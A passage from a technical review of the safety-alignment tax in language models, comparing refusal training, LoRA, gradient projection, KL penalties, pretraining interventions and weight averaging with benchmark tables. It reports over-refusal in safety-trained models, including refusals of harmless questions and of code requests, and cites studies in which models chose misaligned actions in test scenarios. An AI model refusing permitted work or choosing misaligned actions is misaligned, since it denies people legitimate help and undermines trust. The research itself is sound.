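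The first number in each cell is average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one programming test. The second is the average success rate of three kinds of attack, so lower is safer.

| Model | Before | Refusals with a check | Bare refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 / 63.3 | 57.4 / 4.0 | 58.4 / 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 / 60.0 | 45.3 / 7.3 | 44.3 / 34.7 |
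| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 / 60.0 | 79.0 / 2.7 | 66.8 / 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 / 52.0 | 74.8 / 2.7 | 54.4 / 26.7 |

With the check, attacks almost stopped working, and no model's reasoning score fell by more than two points. The remaining problem was over-refusal, which rose in all four models. The largest increase was in Qwen3-14B, from 2.7% to 14.7%. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) cites separate work in which mixing refusals with mathematics data reduced over-refusal.

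The two larger models still scored worse after training on bare refusals, even with harmless examples mixed in. But the pattern of their losses doesn't look like forgetting. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500 but only from 71.7% to 52.5% on the much harder AIME, and it improved slightly at programming. If it had forgotten mathematics, it should have failed the hard problems first. Perhaps it learned to skip its reasoning, and did so more often when a problem looked easy. Every dataset in the comparison included the same 100 harmless requests, so we can't tell from these results how much those requests helped.

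*Safety Mid-Training* mixes the two kinds of data more thoroughly, putting safety and general problems into one format and training pretrained models on both at once. The success rate of attacks on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 34.1% to 6.6%, and the model's average score on general tests rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. Much of that rise probably comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

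Comparing models after SFT avoids most of this problem. At 8 billion parameters, the mid-trained model scored 78.1% on general tests, and a model that skipped mid-training but was trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning traces scored 78.3%. Attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time against the mid-trained model and 10.5% of the time against the other. The mid-trained model was therefore much safer and about as capable, though it also had far more training.

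Including general examples in the later SFT made almost no difference to general ability. Across three model sizes and five methods, the average on general tests was 68.9% with an even mix of safety and general examples and 68.8% with safety examples alone, perhaps because the safety examples themselves contained careful reasoning. On the larger scale of mid-training, using only unsafe prompts did lower ability.

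The paper also attributes part of the improvement to the stage at which the model sees the data. Ordinary SFT of the 4-billion-parameter model on the same reasoning traces gave an attack success rate of 22.8% and a general score of 68.9%, while mid-training on them gave an attack success rate of 7.5% and a general score of 74.7%. But both runs started from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from how they trained it rather than the stage. For example, mid-training also teaches the model to predict the prompts.

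Learning safety and reasoning together also made safety last longer. The ordinary 4-billion-parameter model's final safety score was 13.2 points lower after reinforcement learning on general tasks alone than after reinforcement learning on a mix of safety and general tasks. For the mid-trained model, the difference was only 1.4 points.

### Teaching safety during pretraining

If the loss comes from training in sequence, the most thorough solution is to have no separate safety stage, or at least to start teaching safety much earlier. Evidence from other subjects gives this some support. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models that saw specialised data during pretraining kept their advantage over models that saw it only later, regardless of the amount of replay.

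In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this early on with models of 124 million parameters. They wanted the models to avoid offensive text, avoid leaking personal information and write Python in a standard style. Their most successful method, conditional training, scores each sentence or line of the pretraining data and puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model learns from all the text, and after training, users prompt it with the "good" label.

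Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The resulting models predicted the last word of a passage slightly more accurately than models with ordinary pretraining and did about as well on language-understanding tasks, but they did clearly worse on HumanEval, a programming test. Removing the bad text altogether reduced general ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks, as measured by the models' distance from GPT-3, presumably because the models also missed what else they could have learned from that text.

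Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models normally on half of the data and used the feedback only for the rest. These models leaked more personal information (a score of 0.0018) than models that had the feedback throughout (0.0013), so training the behavior away later worked less well than preventing it from the start.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety material was added to the data for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The models trained only on safe text until a chosen point, after which the data also included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 37.2% when this material was included from the start, 36.7% when it was added after a fifth of the training, 35.6% after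 three fifths and 36.1% when it was never added. Starting early therefore didn't reduce ability, and the models that started early also complied with more harmless requests. None of the four models trained on the harmful text in its original form, so the experiment doesn't compare them with ordinary pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For some models, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems that have a tempting chance to misbehave but choose not to. These made up about 1% of the data and didn't replace any of the usual text.

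The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. On scenarios that had no matching documents in the training data, the rates were 40% and 6%. The difference remained after both models received the same post-training, with rates of 34% and 9% when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

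Tice and colleagues also measured ability after post-training, for models that received the documents at different points. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| When the documents came in | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Last 9% of training | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
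| In a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

The models that saw the documents throughout training lost the most, about four points on average and 11 on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). If training in sequence caused the loss, they should have lost the least. This is the clearest result in this area that doesn't fit the forgetting explanation.

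The result is also uncertain, because the researchers could afford only one pretraining run of each kind. They suggest that the changed order of the data may have shifted the scores, and that adding anything to the original web dataset might lower them, because its developers had tuned it closely to several of these tests. As a comparison, *Safety Mid-Training* used the same kind of documents on Qwen3 models. After SFT on a balanced mix, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% on general tests, compared with 65.6% and 68.1% for two models that had skipped the documents. The 8-billion-parameter model scored between its two counterparts.

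*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports a larger test that found no loss of ability but little gain in alignment. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, then gave it reasoning training. It did about as well on GPQA and competitive programming as a model not trained on the documents. The researchers mixed no old data in with the documents, but the later reasoning training may have repaired any damage.

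The model also chose more aligned actions on questions written by Tice and colleagues. But in realistic tests of chat and of longer tasks with tools, it mostly behaved no better than a model trained on stories about *misaligned* AI. If the training barely changed the model's behavior, the absence of a tax is weak evidence that a tax can be avoided.

Other documents may work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on texts that discuss its own specification, which sets out how developers want it to behave. They report that this training substantially reduced misaligned behaviour by AI agents when it came before the usual alignment training.

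## Does restricting how the weights change prevent the loss?

Restricting how the weights change can prevent most of the loss, though this depends largely on what the restriction protects. Penalties for moving away from the original model often preserve old skills only by making the model learn less. Training a small low-rank addition to the weights, or removing the part of each update that would disturb other skills, has made models safer with little loss of ability. But results for low-rank updates conflict on ordinary chat models, and most of the experiments didn't test for over-refusal.

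### Penalties, projections and low-rank updates

The simplest restriction is an L2 penalty, which adds the squared distance from the original weights $\theta_0$ to the training error:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

This makes a change in any weight equally expensive, even though an old skill may depend heavily on some weights and hardly at all on others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) corrects for this by multiplying each term by a sensitivity $F_i$:

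$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

The sensitivities come from the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as its weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* why $F$ is a reasonable measure of sensitivity. If the original model is optimal at a skill, a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ increases its loss on that skill by about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many for a language model, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

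A KL penalty restricts the model's answers and leaves the weights free to move:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

It protects the model's behaviour on the prompts $x$ that go into the average, and not necessarily on any others.

We can compare these restrictions on the two-weight model whose old error is $(a+b-2)^2$ and whose new error is $(a-2)^2$. Training on the old task leaves $a=b=1$. If we then train on the new task with an L2 penalty and $\lambda=1$, the weights settle at $a=1.5$, $b=1$, where both errors are 0.25. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the old error but increases the new one. EWC does no better here. The old task is equally sensitive to both weights, so both get the same $F_i$, and the diagonal omits the fact that lowering $b$ can cancel the effect of raising $a$.

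A projection takes advantage of that cancellation. The old error depends only on $a+b$, so it stays the same when the weights move along $u=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. At the point $(1,1)$, the gradient of the new error is $g=(-2,0)$, and the part of it along $u$ is

$$(g\cdot u)\,u=-\sqrt2\,u=(-1,1).$$

A step against this projected gradient with step size 0.5 moves the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(1.5,0.5)$. The new error falls from 1 to 0.25, and the old error stays at zero. Repeating the step leads to $a=2$, $b=0$, which solves both tasks.

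LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-1 update has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA limits the number of directions in which the weights can change, but it doesn't ensure that those directions are harmless to old skills or limit how far the weights move along them.

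### Rank-1 updates on reasoning models

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tried LoRA on DirectRefusal, the dataset that produced the largest losses in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They used three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, two based on Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters and one based on Llama with 8 billion. They trained all of each model's weights for five passes over the data, and separately trained rank-1 LoRA on the MLP layers, a large part of each block of the network, for ten passes. A second model judged the answers to two sets of harmful questions. They tested reasoning with AIME 2024, GPQA and two programming benchmarks.

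LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 7-billion-parameter model improved across the reasoning tests. A small gap remained for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME and programming, and for the Llama model on AIME. Xue and Mirzasoleiman show the scores only in plots, so the exact size of these drops is hard to state. Because the comparison uses the same starting models and the same refusals, it is good evidence that most of the DirectRefusal tax is avoidable. It covers only plain harmful questions, not jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

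A small change to the weights was enough to make the models safe. Full fine-tuning altered most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model along many directions, with a "stable rank" of about 40 to 100. Yet restricting the change to rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME, and nearly the best on GPQA. Training only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each MLP layer, worked as well as training all three, and better on programming. Training only 16 middle layers out of 48 did about as well as training the whole network on AIME and GPQA, while training only early or late layers did clearly worse. These results fit earlier findings that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses.

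Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure over-refusal. This is a serious gap, because a model can refuse every harmful question and solve every equation yet still refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two other kinds of safety training raised over-refusal in the same 7-billion-parameter model from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4% on the harmless prompts in XSTest. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which also uses LoRA to train reasoning models for safety, includes over-refusal on XSTest in its safety average.

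The programming tests suggest that over-refusal was also part of the original tax. The standard test software starts each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this opening because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often refuse. They suspect the opening explains why an earlier study found high programming scores for a model trained this way. If they are right, the model had kept much of its programming ability but had learned to refuse requests for code.

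### Why a low rank might protect reasoning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified linear model. An old task and a new task each have a matrix of correct weights, $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$. The tasks depend on separate directions of the input, so one matrix could do both almost perfectly. Full fine-tuning still forgets the old task because the new data contain a little random noise in the old task's directions, and setting the weights there to zero minimises the error from that noise.

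LoRA can't erase everything because it has only $r$ directions to work with. If the new task needs $r_{\text{ft}}$ of them, then $\Delta=r-r_{\text{ft}}$ are left over, and training uses these to remove the strongest parts of the old task. The error on the old task is then at most

$$C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})}+\text{a small term},\qquad \text{intdim}(M)=\frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2},$$

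where $C$ is the error of a model that always outputs zero. The intrinsic dimension, intdim, is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. A skill that uses 100 equally strong directions has an intrinsic dimension of 100, and three excess ranks cost it at most about 3% of $C$. If the skill uses only two directions, a single excess rank can cost half of $C$. Too low a rank has its own problem, because the model can't learn a new task that needs many more directions than LoRA provides.

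The theory therefore favours LoRA when the new behaviour is simple and the old skill is complex. In simulations, no rank kept both errors below 0.05 when the old task had an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, but a wide range of ranks did when it was 118.5. Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer that reasoning in a language model has a high intrinsic dimension because reasoning is complicated, but they did not measure it. The linear model is also trained to minimum error, which gives the noise time to erase the old task, whereas real safety training may last only a few passes over the data.

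### Conflicting results on chat models

To test the theory, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave the same kind of safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model with no special training in reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and performance on three language-understanding tests. Their explanation is that instruction following is simpler than reasoning, and so lower-dimensional. That may be right, but this model is also less than a quarter the size of the smallest reasoning model they tested, which could matter just as much.

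*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that LoRA training on refusals alone made larger chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) much safer with little effect on general performance. Full fine-tuning substantially worsened the Qwen model's open-ended writing and reasoning, even with general data mixed in.

Sun and colleagues tested LoRA on the same two chat models and got much worse results. These are the scores for following precise instructions (IFEval), in per cent:

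| Model and safety training | Original | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 67.3 | 57.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 67.3 | 41.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, SFT then DPO | 67.3 | 43.3 | 16.8 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 64.3 | 57.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 7B, DPO | 64.3 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT then DPO | 64.3 | 51.9 | 29.4 |

LoRA did worse than full training in five of the six comparisons. After SFT and DPO with LoRA, the Llama model scored 10.3% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Forgetting science alone wouldn't push the score below guessing, so the model was probably refusing questions or giving answers that the test couldn't parse.

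A low rank evidently doesn't guarantee protection. Even a rank-1 update can be large, and these studies differ in their data and training settings. An update can also be too small to make the model safer. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data with LoRA and a lower learning rate, the model became no safer. LoRA may need fairly careful tuning to teach refusals without harming other abilities.

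### Keeping updates away from other skills

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (NSPO), choose the permitted directions explicitly. They run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks through the original model and collect the inputs to each weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

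$$(W+\Delta)K=WK,$$

and the layer responds to all those inputs exactly as before. To find such updates, they compute the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$ and keep those with eigenvalues near zero, which are the directions that the collected inputs hardly use. With these as the columns of $\hat U$, multiplying the safety gradient by $\hat U\hat U^{\top}$ removes everything else.

They trained two chat models by GRPO, with a reward from a safety classifier and no KL penalty. The first two rows give the percentage of harmful answers, so lower is safer:

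| Test | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful answers) | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful answers) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
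| AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

There is almost no tax apart from the Llama model's three-point drop on everyday requests. Both models were already fairly safe before this training, so they had less to learn than a reasoning model that answers most harmful questions.

The most informative comparison is with W-DOOR, an earlier method that trains on safe answers and pushes the model away from harmful ones. It made the Qwen model as safe as NSPO did on HarmBench, with 0.5% harmful answers, and somewhat safer on SORRY-Bench. But the model's MATH score fell from 74.8% to 37.2% with W-DOOR, while the NSPO model scored 75.1%. This level of safety therefore did not require the loss in mathematics.

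When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples used in NSPO from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more ability but became less safe, because more protected directions leave less room for the safety updates. The main results include no test of over-refusal. AlpacaEval would reveal a model that refused ordinary requests, but probably not one that refused harmless requests only when they contained alarming words.

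Sun and colleagues use gradients in place of layer inputs. Their method, OGPSA, computes the gradients of the error on small sets of general examples and turns them into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $U$. It then removes those directions from each safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-U\big(U^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

In the two-weight model, the old task's gradient points along $(1,1)$, so this method gives the same projected step as before. But at the exact minimum of the old task's loss, that gradient is zero, so the method has nothing to remove. NSPO avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the old error.

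Sun and colleagues protected helpfulness and truthfulness, with 100 to 200 examples of each proving enough. The table compares the original models with ordinary safety training (SFT then DPO) and with the same training plus OGPSA. Higher is better throughout, and the first two tests measure safety:

| Test | Llama original | Llama ordinary | Llama OGPSA | Qwen original | Qwen ordinary | Qwen OGPSA |
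|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

OGPSA recovered about 97% of the Qwen model's lost instruction following with little change in safety, although the model's MMLU knowledge score fell slightly further. It recovered 60% in the Llama model, but left that model less safe than ordinary training did. Mixing in 10,000 general examples instead of using OGPSA was much worse for safety, with the Llama model scoring only 17.6% on WildChat.

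The paper's headline figure makes the improvement look larger. Sun and colleagues average the relative change from the original model over ten tests, and this average rises from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. But the original Llama model scores only 1.9% on SimpleQA, so a rise from 0.3% to 3.3% on that test adds almost 16 percentage points to the average, more than its entire increase. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

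Their XSTest scores probably cover only the benchmark's 200 harmful prompts, not the 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. They list XSTest as a safety score, and almost all the values are multiples of 0.5, as percentages of 200 prompts would be.

The projection protects only the skills that the reference examples cover. When Sun and colleagues applied DPO to the Qwen model with only helpfulness examples as the reference, its SimpleQA score stayed at 1.9%, compared with 3.3% originally. Truthfulness examples raised the score to 3.2%, but instruction following fell to 61.7%, below its level without the projection.

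### Do the safe directions stay safe?

Springer and colleagues argue that keeping weight updates at right angles to the important directions gives false reassurance. They study the reverse of the alignment tax, in which an aligned model loses its safety when trained on an ordinary task, but their geometric argument could also apply to other skills.

Suppose an old skill is sensitive to a weight $s$ and unaffected by a weight $f$, and the new task's error is $-f+fs$. At $f=s=0$, the gradient with respect to $(f,s)$ is $(-1,0)$, so the first small step changes only $f$. But as $f$ rises, the error begins to slope in the direction of $s$, and training pushes $s$ down. After a short training time $t$, $f\approx t$ and $s\approx -t^2/2$. The loss on the old skill grows with $s^2$, and therefore with $t^4$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, which could make a gradual process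 look like a sudden failure.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their proof assumes that the old skill depends on a few very sensitive directions, that the first update avoids them almost completely, and that the curvature of the new task's error pushes later updates towards them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* adds evidence that avoiding conflict at the start isn't enough. Harmless training data damaged safety about as much even when it contained no examples whose gradients clearly conflicted with safety.

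The argument is a good objection to relying on the first gradient, but a weaker one to projecting at every step. In the example, removing the $s$ component at each step keeps $s$ at zero. Projection then fails only if the sensitive directions change during training. Sun and colleagues found signs that they do. When the team estimated the protected directions only once, the Qwen model scored 1.5% on SimpleQA after DPO, no better than without projection. Updating the directions every five steps raised the score to 3.4%, close to the original.

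NSPO fixes its directions in advance but should suffer less from this problem, because the equation $(W+\Delta)K=WK$ holds for large updates as well as small ones. If every layer gives the same output on the general examples, the next layer receives the same input, so $K$ stays the same. NSPO can still cause some damage, because Niu and colleagues treat small eigenvalues as zero and can't collect inputs for every skill.

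Springer and colleagues trained two small chat models on seven datasets and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with directions important for safety. They didn't test any projection method. The overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. The researchers suggest that LoRA may introduce strong new directions that the original Fisher matrix misses.

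### Preserving alignment while teaching a new skill

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods on the reverse problem in *Selective Generalization*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. They had only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers available.

Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment on other subjects. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better balance, as did DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Two methods that restrict LoRA updates to particular directions, Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, did poorly.

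In the other experiment, Gemma-2b-it learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model got better at mathematics but also began to agree with users who were wrong. Projecting the mathematics gradients away from the alignment gradients gave the best combination of skill and honesty, though the results varied widely across six training runs.

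Azarbal and colleagues still found a tradeoff between learning and alignment in both experiments. This is weak evidence that the tradeoff is unavoidable, because they used few alignment examples, which covered a narrow range of situations. In further tests, alignment examples mainly protected behaviour on subjects related to those in the examples.

### Why KL can predict forgetting when a KL penalty doesn't prevent it

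Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model forgets more as its answers on the new task move further from the original model's. Yet a KL penalty 100 times stronger than usual failed to repair InstructGPT's losses. Both findings can be true, because a penalty can keep the answers closer to the original model's by stopping the model from learning.

The two-weight model shows how. If its outputs are bell curves of fixed width, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared change in output. The new task's output is $a$, so a KL penalty on new data means minimising

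$$(a-2)^2+\lambda(a-1)^2.$$

Nothing in this expression moves $b$ away from 1, and the result is the same compromise as with L2. A penalty on the old task's output, $a+b$, gives a different objective:

$$(a-2)^2+\lambda(a+b-2)^2.$$

Its minimum is $a=2$, $b=0$ for any positive $\lambda$, and the model learns the new task without forgetting the old one.

Springer and colleagues prove that if the original model is optimal at a skill, the loss on that skill equals the KL divergence on the skill's own data. The divergence on new data is only a substitute. It can work well for comparing training methods that teach the new task equally well, since some of them change the model more than necessary. But penalizing the divergence on new data also opposes the changes that the new task requires.

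Experiments with language models fit this explanation. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a KL penalty on the new answers while training Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the earlier abilities. Marek and colleagues instead computed the penalty on replayed text, which led to less forgetting than any of their other methods. The KL penalty that worked for Azarbal and colleagues also used examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep.

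InstructGPT's penalty also couldn't restore what SFT had removed, because it kept the model close to its state after SFT.

The divergence on new data doesn't always predict forgetting well either. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a biomedical one. Each correlation is based on only six training runs, so neither result is very reliable.

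Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed on whether the penalty matters. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) found that removing it from GRPO caused no extra forgetting, although training became unstable. In Niu and colleagues' safety training, the model lost considerable ability under GRPO without the penalty. Adding the penalty prevented most of that loss but left the model much less safe, presumably because it also discouraged changes to the original model's harmful answers. Their paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so its actual strength is unclear. None of these experiments applied a KL penalty only to mathematics and other general text during safety training, which would protect those skills while leaving the model free to change its answers to harmful questions.

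## Does averaging the weights from before and after recover the ability?

Averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment recovers part of the lost ability, and a few averaged models did better than the aligned model on everything the researchers measured. But most studies of averaging assessed alignment by reward or by which answers a judge preferred. There is little evidence on safety, and it is less encouraging. Moving a tenth of the way back to the pretrained weights removed about two thirds of one model's gain on a safety test, and all of another's.

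### Why a point between two models can work

If $\theta_0$ are the weights before alignment and $\theta$ the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta.$$

This is the original model when $\alpha=0$ and the aligned model when $\alpha=1$. Averaging requires no data or further training, so researchers can try many values of $\alpha$ on a finished model.

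Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a useless model, because a given weight does a different job in each. An aligned model starts from the original model's weights, so most of its weights still do the same job. The error often stays low along the straight line between the weights of two such models, which researchers call linear mode connectivity.

The two-weight model from the earlier sections, with an old error of $(a+b-2)^2$ and a new error of $(a-2)^2$, shows how averaging can recover some of the old ability while losing little of the new one. Training on the new task moves the weights from $a=b=1$ to $a=2$, $b=1$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the first point to the second, the old error is $\alpha^2$ and the new error is $(1-\alpha)^2$. Moving back from $\alpha=1$ to $\alpha=0.8$ lowers the old error from 1 to 0.64 but raises the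 new error only from 0 to 0.04, because the new error is nearly flat around its minimum.

The same example shows how averaging can mislead. The weights $a=2$, $b=0$ solve both tasks, but they aren't on the line. Someone who plotted only the averaged models would see a smooth tradeoff, even though the two tasks don't conflict.

### Lin and colleagues' comparison

Lin and colleagues instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data are public, and then trained it with RLHF on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their main algorithm was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer to each, and the model trains on those.

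They measured the tax on three groups of tests: common sense (four sets of multiple-choice questions), reading comprehension, and translation from French to English. As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading and translation kept getting worse. Common sense improved at first and then declined.

To reduce the loss, Lin and colleagues then tried stopping training after two to eight rounds, penalising changes to the weights by their absolute size (L1) or squared size (L2), and training with LoRA. They also tried taking a moving average of the weights during training, as well as distillation, which here means penalising changes to the model's output. All of these reduced the tax, but also the reward. When they varied the strength of each method and plotted ability against reward, plain averaging gave better combinations of the two than nearly all the others. It also worked much better than a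 KL penalty when they trained with PPO.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other remedies. To combine them with rejection sampling, the researchers first ran the reward training until the reward levelled off, then retrained the starting model on the best answers collected along the way. The model being retrained hadn't generated those answers itself, and training on such data tends to cause more forgetting. LoRA also needed a rank of 512 to reach a reasonable reward when it changed only the MLP layers, whereas rank 1 was enough to teach reasoning models to refuse.

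Replay did better than averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation. This is surprising because replay recovered most of the loss in InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, or about 1.6 billion tokens. They suggest this was still too little of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens to cover every ability. Their paper gives the share as 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another. By those token counts it is about 0.13%, which is still tiny.

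### Why averaging might beat a penalty

In the two-weight model, an L2 penalty gives exactly the same points as averaging, so the flatness of the error can't explain why averaging beat the penalty. Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the variety of features the two models use.

Suppose a model classifies things by adding up evidence from $n$ weak features, each of which fails with probability $p$. A second model also uses $n$ features, and the two have $n_o$ in common. If both models learned the same task, the accuracy of each alone and of their average is

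$$F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad F_p\!\left((1-p)\frac{\sqrt2\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right),$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. The averaged model is therefore as accurate as a single model with $2n^2/(n+n_o)$ features. If each model uses 100 features and they share none, the average performs like a model with 200. If they share 50, it performs like a model with 133, and if they share all 100, nothing is gained. A varied set of features is less likely to fail all at once.

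In this theory, averaging makes no difference when the two tasks have no answers in common. Lin and colleagues therefore expect it to help most where the tasks resemble each other. They argue that the resemblance is greatest in the early layers, since a better representation of words should help with both translation and scoring well on a reward model.

The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions, namely a single-layer classifier, equally strong orthogonal features, and little noise. Under these assumptions, the averaged model is never worse than either parent model at that parent's own task. Real averaged models usually lose some reward, so the theory can explain why averaging helps but not why a tradeoff remains.

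### Different averages for different layers

The results supported the prediction about early layers. Lin and colleagues split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the rest as they were after RLHF. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the language test scores. The same happened in models trained with DPO and PPO.

They turned this into a method called heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each of the three blocks its own $\alpha$. The mean of the three values stays fixed, so the model as a whole moves equally far back toward its earlier weights. To choose the values, they collected about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model and searched for the combination that made those answers most likely. This consistently improved on plain averaging. Using six or nine blocks raised the reward further but reduced reading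 comprehension, probably because the extra freedom let the search overfit to the reward.

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which reduced the tax in their experiments without hurting alignment. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made. It would be surprising if so little of the change kept all of the benefit, so the experiments may have used $\alpha$ as the weight on the model from before RLHF instead.

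They also tested the method at this setting on two public 7-billion-parameter chat models that had been through DPO. GPT-4 judged how often the models' answers beat its own:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
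| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

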